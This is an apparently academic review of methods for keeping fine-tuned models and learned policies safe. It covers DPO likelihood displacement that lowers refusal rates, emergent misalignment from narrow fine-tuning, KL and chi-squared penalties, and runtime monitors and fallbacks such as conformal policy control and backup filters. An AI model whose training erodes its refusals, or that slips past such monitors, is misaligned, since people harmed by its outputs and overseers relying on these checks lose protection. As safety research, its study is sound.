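Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) show in *Unintentional Unalignment* that DPO can shift probability from the preferred response to one with the opposite meaning. DPO trains a model to widen the gap between the preferred and the rejected response, and the gap can widen while both become less likely, provided the rejected one falls faster. When the preferred response becomes less likely, they call it "likelihood displacement". This does little damage if the probability goes to responses with a similar meaning. But when they trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer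 "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell on average from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

They explain this geometrically. A language model represents each word as a vector, and DPO moves the model's internal state in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. Suppose that, on a single axis of agreement, "Never" is at −1.5, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference is +0.5, which points towards "Yes". A word's score is its position times the state, so moving the state by +0.5 lowers the score of "Never" by 0.75 and that of "No" by 0.5, and raises that of "Yes" by 0.5. Training has raised "No" relative to "Never", as intended, but it has also raised "Yes" relative to both.

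Refusals can displace each other in the same way. Razin and colleagues trained two moderately safe models solely to refuse unsafe prompts. Each model generated two responses to every prompt, and the researchers labeled refusals as better than compliance. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so they used a separate scoring model to choose the better one.

| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
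|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out ones. Several conditions were favourable: the reference had produced the data, its probabilities were exact, and the training was meant to improve safety. Harm still increased because the objective controlled only the relative probability of two refusals, so the probability of complying could rise.

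A moderate KL limit would not have prevented the change in Llama, because the reference was not very safe to begin with. It already complied with 25.6% of the prompts, and raising that to 66.6% requires a KL divergence of only about 0.37 nats if all prompts are alike.

Better data prevented the fall in refusal rates. Razin and colleagues scored each pair of responses by how similar the model's internal representations of the two were. When they trained on only the 5% of pairs that were least similar, refusal rates rose. Adding a supervised loss term that directly raises the probability of the preferred response also stopped the fall, but improved refusals less. Training on more varied, human-labelled responses prevented the fall too.

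Razin and colleagues don't claim that DPO usually has this effect, and they note that developers have used it successfully to make models more helpful. Song and colleagues show that a fall in both probabilities can be useful if the network generalises well, because the lost probability can go to a response better than either recorded one. Training with the same objective can therefore make better responses or harmful ones more likely, depending on the network's representations, which designers don't choose directly.

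### A penalty that grows with the density ratio

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, change one line of DPO. Writing $\rho$ for the density ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, they replace $\ln\rho$ with

$$\rho+\ln\rho$$

A chi-squared penalty produces the first term, just as a KL penalty produces the logarithm. The method keeps the logarithm because the best policy under a chi-squared penalty alone can give some responses a probability of zero, and the derivation of DPO then fails.

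The change greatly reduces the best policy's largest possible density ratio. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the ratio can reach $e^{R/\beta}$ with a KL penalty but only $1+R/\beta$ with the mixed penalty. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, these limits are about 22,000 and 11. A response with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy could therefore rise to about 2.2% with the KL penalty, but only to about one in 90,000 with the mixed penalty.

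Huang and colleagues prove that, with $n$ preference pairs from the reference, the learned policy satisfies

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\;\lesssim\;V_{\max}\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

for a comparison policy $\pi^*$ and a suitable $\beta$. Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, and $C^{\pi^*}$ is one plus the chi-squared divergence of $\pi^*$ from the reference, in the definition used earlier. Single-policy coverage is therefore enough. If $\pi^*$ is the reference itself, $C^{\pi^*}=1$, so with enough data the learned policy earns almost as much reward as the reference or more. DPO has no such guarantee, and Huang and colleagues prove that adding a supervised term to DPO doesn't provide one in general.

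The theorem also assumes that the candidate policies include the best one under the mixed penalty, and that no candidate implies a difference in reward greater than $V_{\max}$. Much of the theorem's protection comes from the second assumption. Suppose the reference gives dose C to one patient in a million and a candidate gives it to 90%. The ratio is 900,000, so under DPO the implied reward is $0.1\times\ln 900{,}000$, or about 1.4, which looks reasonable. Under the new formula it is about 90,000, and any sensible cap excludes that candidate. But designers must apply the cap to every possible response, and Huang and colleagues concede that removing all the policies that exceed it may be difficult in practice. Their algorithm clips the differences only for recorded pairs.

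This bound is again weak. With $R=1$, $V_{\max}=2$, a logarithmic term of 20 and 100,000 pairs, the bound on lost reward is about 0.2, or a fifth of the whole range, ignoring constants. For $R=5$, the factor $e^{2R}$ alone is about 22,000. Like the earlier guarantees on return, this one doesn't limit harm, since raters might prefer a detailed answer over a polite refusal when the request is harmful.

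### Training on the model's own answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own solutions to problems in maths or programming, and a program gives 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, argue that this preserves safety. They treat each response as following one of a set of paths, and assume that a path $r$ has a fixed probability $g(r)$ of success and $s(r)$ of safety. Under a KL penalty, the best policy reweights each path by $w(r)=e^{g(r)/\beta}$, so

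$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[s]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]}$$

They state this as an upper bound on the size of the change, though their proof shows it is exact. If safety and success are independent under the reference, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. If successful paths tend to be less safe, safety falls. For example, suppose half of the reference's paths always succeed and are safe 90% of the time, while the other half never succeed and are always safe. The reference is safe 95% of the time, and a policy that strongly favours success is safe 90% of the time.

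The theorem doesn't cover how training on one kind of prompt changes a model's answers to another. Training uses only maths or programming prompts, but the same network weights also produce the answers to harmful requests. In supervised fine-tuning, harmless examples weakened refusals in this way. Independence seems plausible for harmful requests, because a reward for correct maths is zero whatever the model answers. All paths then have equal weight, and the best policy copies the reference. But this reasoning assumes that the policy can be optimised separately for every possible prompt.

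Without assuming independence, Cho and colleagues bound the change in safety by the square root of the chi-squared divergence. They trained with very weak penalties, $\beta=0.0001$ and $0.001$, which allow the policy to use almost only successful paths. If those make up 10% of the reference's paths, the chi-squared divergence is about 9 and the bound is about 3, which is uninformative because safety can't change by more than 1.

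The experiments are more encouraging. Cho and colleagues gave models harmful prompts from five test sets and used a classifier to judge the responses. The average rate of harmful responses rose by 0.25 after supervised fine-tuning and fell by 0.03 after reinforcement learning. The results were less uniform on the largest test set, which has 1,000 prompts.

| Starting model | Training | Harmful before | Harmful after |
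|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement, maths | 0.261 | 0.282 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement, code | 0.143 | 0.149 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement, maths | 0.143 | 0.171 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement, maths | 0.099 | 0.157 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement, maths (GRPO) | 0.626 | 0.526 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement, maths (REINFORCE++) | 0.626 | 0.380 |
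| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 0.099 | 0.275 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 0.099 | 0.503 |

Reinforcement learning made four of the six models more harmful on this test. The other two began from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was already unsafe. Weighting all five test sets by their number of prompts reproduces the published averages. With that weighting, average harmfulness fell by 0.03 across all six models but rose by about 0.02 when those two are left out. The second figure is more relevant to whether a safe starting model stays safe.

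That rise is only a tenth of the increase after supervised fine-tuning. But the two methods used different data, and the supervised models also improved far more. On a hard mathematics competition, the 32B model's accuracy rose from 13.3% to 16.7% with reinforcement learning, and to 60.0% and 53.3% with the two kinds of supervised training. Reinforcement learning may have preserved safety partly by changing the model less.

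Research on forgetting supports this possibility. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned model's KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicts how much earlier ability it loses, in both supervised and reinforcement learning. Supervised training on answers from a reinforcement-trained model gave the same balance between learning and forgetting as reinforcement learning, so the source of the answers mattered more than the algorithm. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds that supervised training causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning, but shows in a simplified model that the reverse can hold if the starting policy has only one typical kind of answer. These results concern abilities, and safety may follow a different pattern.

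### A KL penalty during fine-tuning

Designers can add a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning too. Researchers have tested the penalty mainly against emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes emergent misalignment from weakened refusal because the misaligned model can give harmful answers to innocent questions.

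Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on subtly harmful answers about four subjects. They added a penalty of 0.1 times the KL divergence between the trained model and the original, calculated on the same training data. They also tried mixing in 5% ordinary examples, chosen because misaligned models assigned them much lower probability than the aligned model did. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, which was 0.08% before training.

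| Subject of the training data | No defence | KL penalty | Selected ordinary examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.01 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Law | 25.29 | 2.21 | 0.79 |
| Medicine | 19.75 | 1.58 | 1.48 |
| Security | 26.25 | 2.04 | 1.26 |

The penalty prevented over 90% of the broad misbehaviour, but on three of the subjects the rate was still about 20 to 28 times the original model's. The penalty also reduced harmful answers within the trained subject by 31% to 62%.

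A KL penalty restricts useful changes as well as harmful ones. Kaczér and colleagues trained the model on arithmetic in which the symbols had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, but with the penalty the model learned nothing. The penalty did not lower accuracy on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, where the model scored 44.6% with it and 41.6% without. In reinforcement learning on school maths, the penalty lowered accuracy from 90.7% to 87.7%. With the selected examples, the model learned all of these tasks.

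The result on general questions is surprising in one respect, because the penalty was measured only on the training prompts and so didn't limit the KL on other prompts. Even an average KL over realistic traffic would barely rise if the model stopped refusing harmful prompts. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, and the model goes from refusing 99.9% of those to complying with all of them. The KL on harmful prompts is 6.9 nats, but the average over all prompts rises by only 0.0007 nats.

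Designers can instead compute the penalty on prompts where they want the model's behavior to stay the same. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) does this with safety prompts, comparing the trained model's full next-word distribution with the safe model's. Its KL is an average over the safe model's distribution, so the penalty can preserve a high refusal rate but, as explained earlier, can't rule out harms that the safe model never causes.

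Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) compared seven methods and found that a simple KL penalty on alignment data worked better than more elaborate defences. They also found that mixing alignment data into the training set was not enough, and that every method gave up some new ability for alignment. Kaczér and colleagues got their best results from mixing, but only after selecting the examples carefully.

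A penalty on other subjects can confine bad behaviour to a single subject. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* describes models trained in this way that give bad medical advice but behave normally otherwise. Later work by the same group, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), found that a little further training without the penalty made the misbehaviour spread, according to Kaczér and colleagues. The 2026 paper's explanation is that general misbehaviour is a more stable and efficient solution for the network than misbehaviour on one subject, so training drifts towards it once the penalty is removed.

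The measurements are uncertain. Each misalignment figure from Kaczér and colleagues comes from a single training run. They count an answer as misaligned if a judge model scores it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that such rates change substantially when researchers score the same answers with another judge or threshold. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but the effect was largely due to differences in answer length. Once the lengths matched, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly.

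All these defences require whoever does the fine-tuning to cooperate. Developers who release a model's weights can't make later users train with a penalty, so *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) changes the starting model. Its method, FRPO, aims to train a policy whose safety reward stays high as later training moves the model away from it. In tests on Mistral and Qwen models, FRPO with the right setting preserved more of that reward as the KL divergence grew during fine-tuning on Alpaca.

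## Keeping the reference in use after training

Most of the methods so far produce a learned policy that runs alone. Designers who still have the reference policy can run the two together. The safety guarantee then covers the combination, even if the learned policy has no guarantee of its own.

### Calibrating a cap on the density ratio

Prinster and colleagues call their method conformal policy control. It limits each action's probability under the learned policy to $\beta$ times its probability under the reference, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

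$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a\mid x)=\frac{\min\big(\pi(a\mid x),\;\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\big)}{\psi(\beta)}$$

Here $x$ is the context, such as a patient's condition, and $\psi(\beta)$ is the sum that the rescaling divides by. The resulting policy equals the reference when $\beta$ is small enough and the learned policy when $\beta$ is large enough. For values in between, no action becomes more than $\beta/\psi(\beta)$ times as likely as under the reference.

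Such a cap already limits harm by the density ratio inequality, but that limit assumes that the policy turns every permitted departure into harm. Prinster and colleagues instead estimate the harm of each blend from the reference's own records. Each record $i$ has a loss $\ell_i$ between 0 and $B$, and its weight $w_i$ is the density ratio between the blend and the reference, as in importance sampling. The estimate also includes one imaginary case with the largest possible loss and the largest possible weight, which stands in for the unknown next case:

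$$\hat R(\beta)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i+w_{\max}B}{\sum_i w_i+w_{\max}}$$

The algorithm starts from the smallest $\beta$ and raises it until the estimate would exceed the tolerance, $\alpha$. It stops at the first failure, even if a higher $\beta$ would pass, because choosing the highest $\beta$ that passes would favour blends whose harm the records understate by chance.

In the dosing example, the reference policy's records cover 1,000 patients. Of the 900 given dose A, 9 suffered serious harm, as did 6 of the 100 given dose B. Suppose a learned policy gives A to 10% of patients and B to 90%. At the same rates of harm, it would seriously harm 5.5% of patients, which exceeds the 2% tolerance.

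| Cap $\beta$ | Patients given B | Estimated harm, with the imaginary case | True harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 (the reference) | 10.0% | 1.60% | 1.50% |
| 0.15 | 13.0% | 1.78% | 1.65% |
| 0.20 | 16.7% | 2.00% | 1.83% |
| 0.25 | 20.0% | 2.20% | 2.00% |
| 9 (the learned policy) | 90.0% | 6.34% | 5.50% |

If the algorithm raises the cap in steps of 0.01, it stops at 0.20. The formula then leaves A at 10% and cuts B from 90% to 2%. Rescaling these percentages to sum to 100% gives B to one patient in six, which is 1.67 times as often as under the reference. Without any records of harm, the designers could have allowed a ratio of only 4/3.

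Dose C is excluded at every cap because each cap is a multiple of the reference's probability of giving C, which is zero. If the learned policy gives everyone C, no probability remains to rescale. Prinster and colleagues suggest first mixing a little of the reference into the learned policy. In this case, capping the blend leaves only the reference.

With three doses, the designers can calculate the blend directly. A language model has too many possible outputs to compute $\psi(\beta)$ by summing over them, so the method uses rejection sampling. It draws an action from the reference and keeps it with probability $\min(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}},\beta)/\beta$, drawing again after each rejection. With $\beta=0.20$, it keeps every B and 56% of the As. Out of 100 draws, it keeps about 50 As and 10 Bs, which is again one B in six. When the cap is high, drawing from the learned policy and rejecting the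 actions that exceed the cap is more efficient. Neither version requires retraining, so the same two policies can serve hospitals with different tolerances.

### What the theorem assumes

Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss of the blend satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell]\;\le\;\alpha+\max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how unstable the calibration is. It is the average relative change in the chosen cap when one record replaces another. With a tolerance of 2%, a maximum loss of 1 and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the guarantee is just under 3%. In the example, one more harmed patient on B would lower the cap from 0.20 to 0.16. Few records have that much influence, so the average change is much smaller, but the theorem doesn't supply a value for it.

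The reference's true expected loss must be within the tolerance. Prinster and colleagues consider this a mild assumption, because designers who know little can set a loose tolerance. The assumption is more demanding for rare catastrophes. The imaginary case keeps the estimate at or above $B/(n+1)$ for $n$ records, so with $B = 1$, a tolerance of one in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 records, even if none of them contains harm.

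The designers must also know the action probabilities of both policies. Doctors' probabilities are unknown, and a fitted copy of their policy would give the wrong weights. Hidden information also leads to wrong weights. In the earlier example, doctors could see that some patients were frail but didn't record it. A blend that gives nearly everyone the drug would have an estimated bleeding rate of about 2.2%, so it would pass at a tolerance of 3%, but it would cause bleeding in nearly 10% of patients.

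Finally, contexts must come from the same distribution as before. This is more likely to hold for a single decision per patient than for a long stay, in which today's dose changes tomorrow's condition. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) caps the ratio at every decision of an episode and bounds the probability of a violation over the whole episode. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) object in *SAFEADAPT* that this bound grows with episode length until it guarantees nothing.

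### Experiments and averages

Prinster and colleagues' most demanding experiment imitated the design of biological molecules. A small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols, many of which were infeasible because they broke hidden rules. After each round, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the results with DPO. The infeasible share quickly rose above 80% without control, but followed the chosen tolerance with it. Tolerances above 60% led to slightly better sequences than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer trials. An infeasible sequence only wastes a trial, so the experiment tested whether the method hits its target, not whether it can keep serious harm rare.

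A second task was to find the maximum of a mathematical function, with a tolerated violation rate of 40%. A standard method for constrained search exceeded that rate at all three settings tested. Adding the cap kept violations well below 40%, with similar or better rewards. In a third task, an algorithm chose which data to learn from, and the cap held violations to 20% while the prediction error still fell.

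These experiments used approximate weights, but the theorem covers only exact ones. After the first round, the records come from several past policies, and computing the exact weights would require summing over every order in which the records could have arrived. The researchers instead treated the past policies as one mixture and took the largest weight from a sample of actions.

Even with exact weights, the guarantee holds only on average over contexts and possible sets of records. A 2% average rate of harm could mean 20% among the frailest tenth of patients and none among the rest. It could also mean that a few hospitals drew misleading records and ended up far above 2%. The importance-sampling tests described earlier control the second risk by limiting the probability of accepting a bad policy. But they can only accept or reject a candidate, whereas conformal policy control can turn an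 unsafe policy into a usable one.

### Handing control back to the reference

The designers can also let the learned policy act freely and switch to the reference when a monitor detects danger. This can fail even if the monitor works perfectly and the reference has never caused an accident.

The reference's clean record covers only the situations that its own actions lead to, so it may not be safe when it takes over from the learned policy. Suppose a car is approaching a wall, and its brakes reduce its speed by 5 metres per second every second. The reference drives at 10 metres per second and brakes when the wall is 15 metres away, which is enough because it needs only 10 metres to stop. The learned policy drives at 20 metres per second and needs 40 metres to stop. If the monitor hands over control at 15 metres, the reference brakes immediately but still hits the wall at 15.8 metres per second.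 Similarly, doctors who take over from a learned policy in a hospital can't withdraw a dose that the patient has already received.

The repair is to hand over while the reference can still recover. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, state the condition precisely. Let $\mathcal C$ be the set of safe states, and let $\mathcal S_0$ be a smaller set that the system never leaves once it is there with the backup policy in control. For the car, $\mathcal S_0$ could be standing still in front of the wall. If $x_t(s)$ is the state $t$ seconds after the backup takes over in state $s$, the recoverable set is

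$$\mathcal R=\big\{s:\;x_t(s)\in\mathcal C\text{ for all }0\le t\le T,\;\;x_T(s)\in\mathcal S_0\big\}$$

Before each decision, the monitor predicts the path the system would follow if the learned policy acted for one more interval and the backup then took over. If that path stays in $\mathcal C$ and ends in $\mathcal S_0$, the learned policy acts; otherwise, the backup does. With decisions once a second, the fast car covers 20 metres before the next decision and then needs 40 metres to stop, so the learned policy keeps control only while the wall is at least 60 metres away.

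If the system starts in a recoverable state and the predictions are correct, it never leaves $\mathcal C$. The learned policy acts only when the check has established that the next state is recoverable. If the check fails, the system is still in a recoverable state, and the backup can carry out the recovery that the previous check found. This argument doesn't depend on how the learned policy works, so the policy may be an enormous neural network. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) uses a related theorem that the recoverable set contains $\mathcal S_0$ and that some controller can keep the system in the recoverable set forever.

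The backup doesn't have to recover from every safe state, so the monitor may stop a learned policy that was in no danger. If the learned policy would steer safely around an obstacle but the backup can only brake, the check fails. Kim and colleagues describe a method called gatekeeper that reduces this problem by also considering later handovers. For example, it lets the learned policy continue if its path is safe for the next three seconds and the backup could recover then, even if the backup couldn't recover after one second.

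A better backup also makes the check less restrictive. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a backup for a simple simulated vehicle moving at 5 metres per second and allowed it three seconds to reach $\mathcal S_0$. A separate calculation found the grid points from which at least one controller could keep the vehicle safe, and the backup's recoverable set included 98.18% of them. The separate calculation becomes impractical for systems with many variables.

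### Recovery when the dynamics are uncertain

All of this requires predicting what the system will do, which is harder for a hospital patient than for a car. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) replaces the known dynamics with a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty. The learned policy may act at step $t$ only if recovery would succeed with probability at least $1-\varepsilon_t$. If the system starts in $\mathcal S_0$, the probability of ever leaving the safe states is at most the sum of the $\varepsilon_t$. Keeping this bound at 1% over 1,000 decisions therefore requires the $\varepsilon_t$ to average at most 0.001%.

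Goodall and Belardinelli's method still assumes a backup controller, a set of states within which that controller keeps the system, smooth dynamics and a known limit on outside disturbances. It also improves its model with data gathered while the system runs. A designer with only old records has to build the model from them, and they may include little of the fast driving or high doses for which the check matters most.

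The reference can take over safely without any prediction if the conditions of the earlier theorem about support hold. The learned policy then reaches only states that the harmless reference could also have reached, so the reference would cause no harm from there. Recovery becomes doubtful once the learned policy does something the reference never does.

Designers can also train the learned policy to need fewer interruptions. The method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) penalises the learner for each action that the safeguard replaces. The deployed policy can then earn a high return, except where the safeguard would also have interrupted the best policy.

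### Withholding answers from a language model

A language model has a simpler fallback, because the system around it can withhold an answer and refer the question to a person. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) does this with several reference models. Its algorithm picks one of $k$ models at random, draws an answer from it, and computes the probability that each of the $k$ models gives that answer. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all $k$. With three models and $s=2$, it never releases an answer that two of the models would never give. It abstains after $R$ rejected answers.

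In each round, the chance of releasing a harmful answer is at most the average harm rate of the $s$ safest models, and over $R$ rounds it is at most $R$ times that. If two of the three models are each harmful in 0.1% of answers and $R=10$, the combination releases a harmful answer at most 1% of the time, however bad the third model is. The designers need to know that two of the models are safe, but not which two. The algorithm will abstain often if the models rarely agree.

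*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) relies on a verifier instead of a safe model. It describes a hospital that updates its own clinical model every week under a contract that allows at most 5% of released answers to fail a rule-based check, for instance on doses and contraindications. Meeting the limit on average across many hospitals would not satisfy this contract, because the limit applies to this hospital's answers at all times.

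Each answer has an uncertainty score, and the system releases the answer if the score is at or below a threshold. To find out which thresholds are safe, the method runs an imaginary bet for each of 15 candidates. The stake starts at 1. Whenever a threshold would release an answer, the method multiplies that threshold's stake by

$$1-\lambda\,(v-\alpha)$$

where $v$ is 1 if the answer fails the check and 0 if it passes, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet, which depends only on earlier results. If the threshold's failure rate is $\alpha$ or higher, the stake doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that such a stake ever reaches 600 is then at most 1 in 600. The method therefore certifies a threshold when its stake reaches a level of this kind, and uses the most permissive certified threshold. Until it has certified one, it releases nothing.

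This caution requires a lot of evidence. With a tolerance of 5%, a required stake of 600 and Khosravi and Huo's bet-sizing rule, about 2,300 answers in a row would have to pass before the first certification. They shorten the wait by starting the bets on calibration data before deployment.

Their theorem bounds the failure rate among released answers at all times simultaneously, with a probability set in advance. The rate is at most $\alpha$ plus a margin that can be large early on but shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of answers released so far. The theorem requires a verifier that always gives the same verdict on the same answer, a score for which higher thresholds never have lower failure rates, and a model that is updated only between rounds. It also requires that a safe threshold doesn't become unsafe between restarts of the bets, apart from a drift that the designers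 have allowed for. It doesn't require that new questions resemble old ones or that any earlier version of the model was safe.

The method never violated the limit in 480 test streams built from eight sets of questions. It also had no violations in 100 repetitions with models that the researchers fine-tuned between rounds, although the tolerances there ranged from 15% to 40%. When the researchers arranged questions in 16 deliberately unfavourable ways, the method again had no violations, but in nine of those arrangements it released no answers, and any system can meet the limit that way. The guarantee covers only what the verifier checks, so an answer with a correct dose and a dangerous omission could count as a success.

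### A safe region around the reference's parameters

SafeAdapt, a method by Anisimov and colleagues, avoids intervention. It keeps the reference's parameters (the numbers that define its neural network) as the centre of a region in which every policy is safe. Designers can then train the policy on a new task as long as its parameters stay in that region.

The designers first label a state-action pair unsafe if the action could lead directly to an unsafe state. The method then searches for the largest box around the reference's parameters in which every network ranks a safe action highest wherever an unsafe one exists. It calculates the range of outputs that the whole box can produce, without testing the networks one by one.

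The test for a safe preference is whether a state's $M$ safe actions together have more than $M/(1+M)$ of the probability. If they do, the most probable safe action has more than $1/(1+M)$ and all the unsafe actions together have less than that, so the most probable action overall must be safe. With three safe actions, they must together have more than 75%. After each update in later training, any parameter that has left the box is moved back to its edge.

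In a test on FrozenLake, a policy learned one map and then trained on a second with holes in different places. After ordinary training on the second map, the policy avoided the holes on the first map in only 10% of episodes. A standard penalty on changing important parameters raised this to 60%, and SafeAdapt raised it to 100%. With all three methods, the policy reached the goal on the second map every time. SafeAdapt's certificate covers only the first map, so the theorem did not guarantee its success on the second.

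The certificate also requires the policy to always take its most probable action. A network that passes the 75% test but samples actions from its probabilities could still take an unsafe action almost a quarter of the time. Every state must also have at least one safe action, which rules out states from which recovery is impossible.

SafeAdapt doesn't require exact transition probabilities, but it does require the designers to know which actions are safe in each state. The sepsis problem has 750 patient states and 25 treatments, so they would have to label 18,750 pairs, including treatments that doctors never gave. Almost any treatment of a very sick patient could be followed by harm, so they would have to label most of the pairs for these patients unsafe, and many states would have no safe action left.
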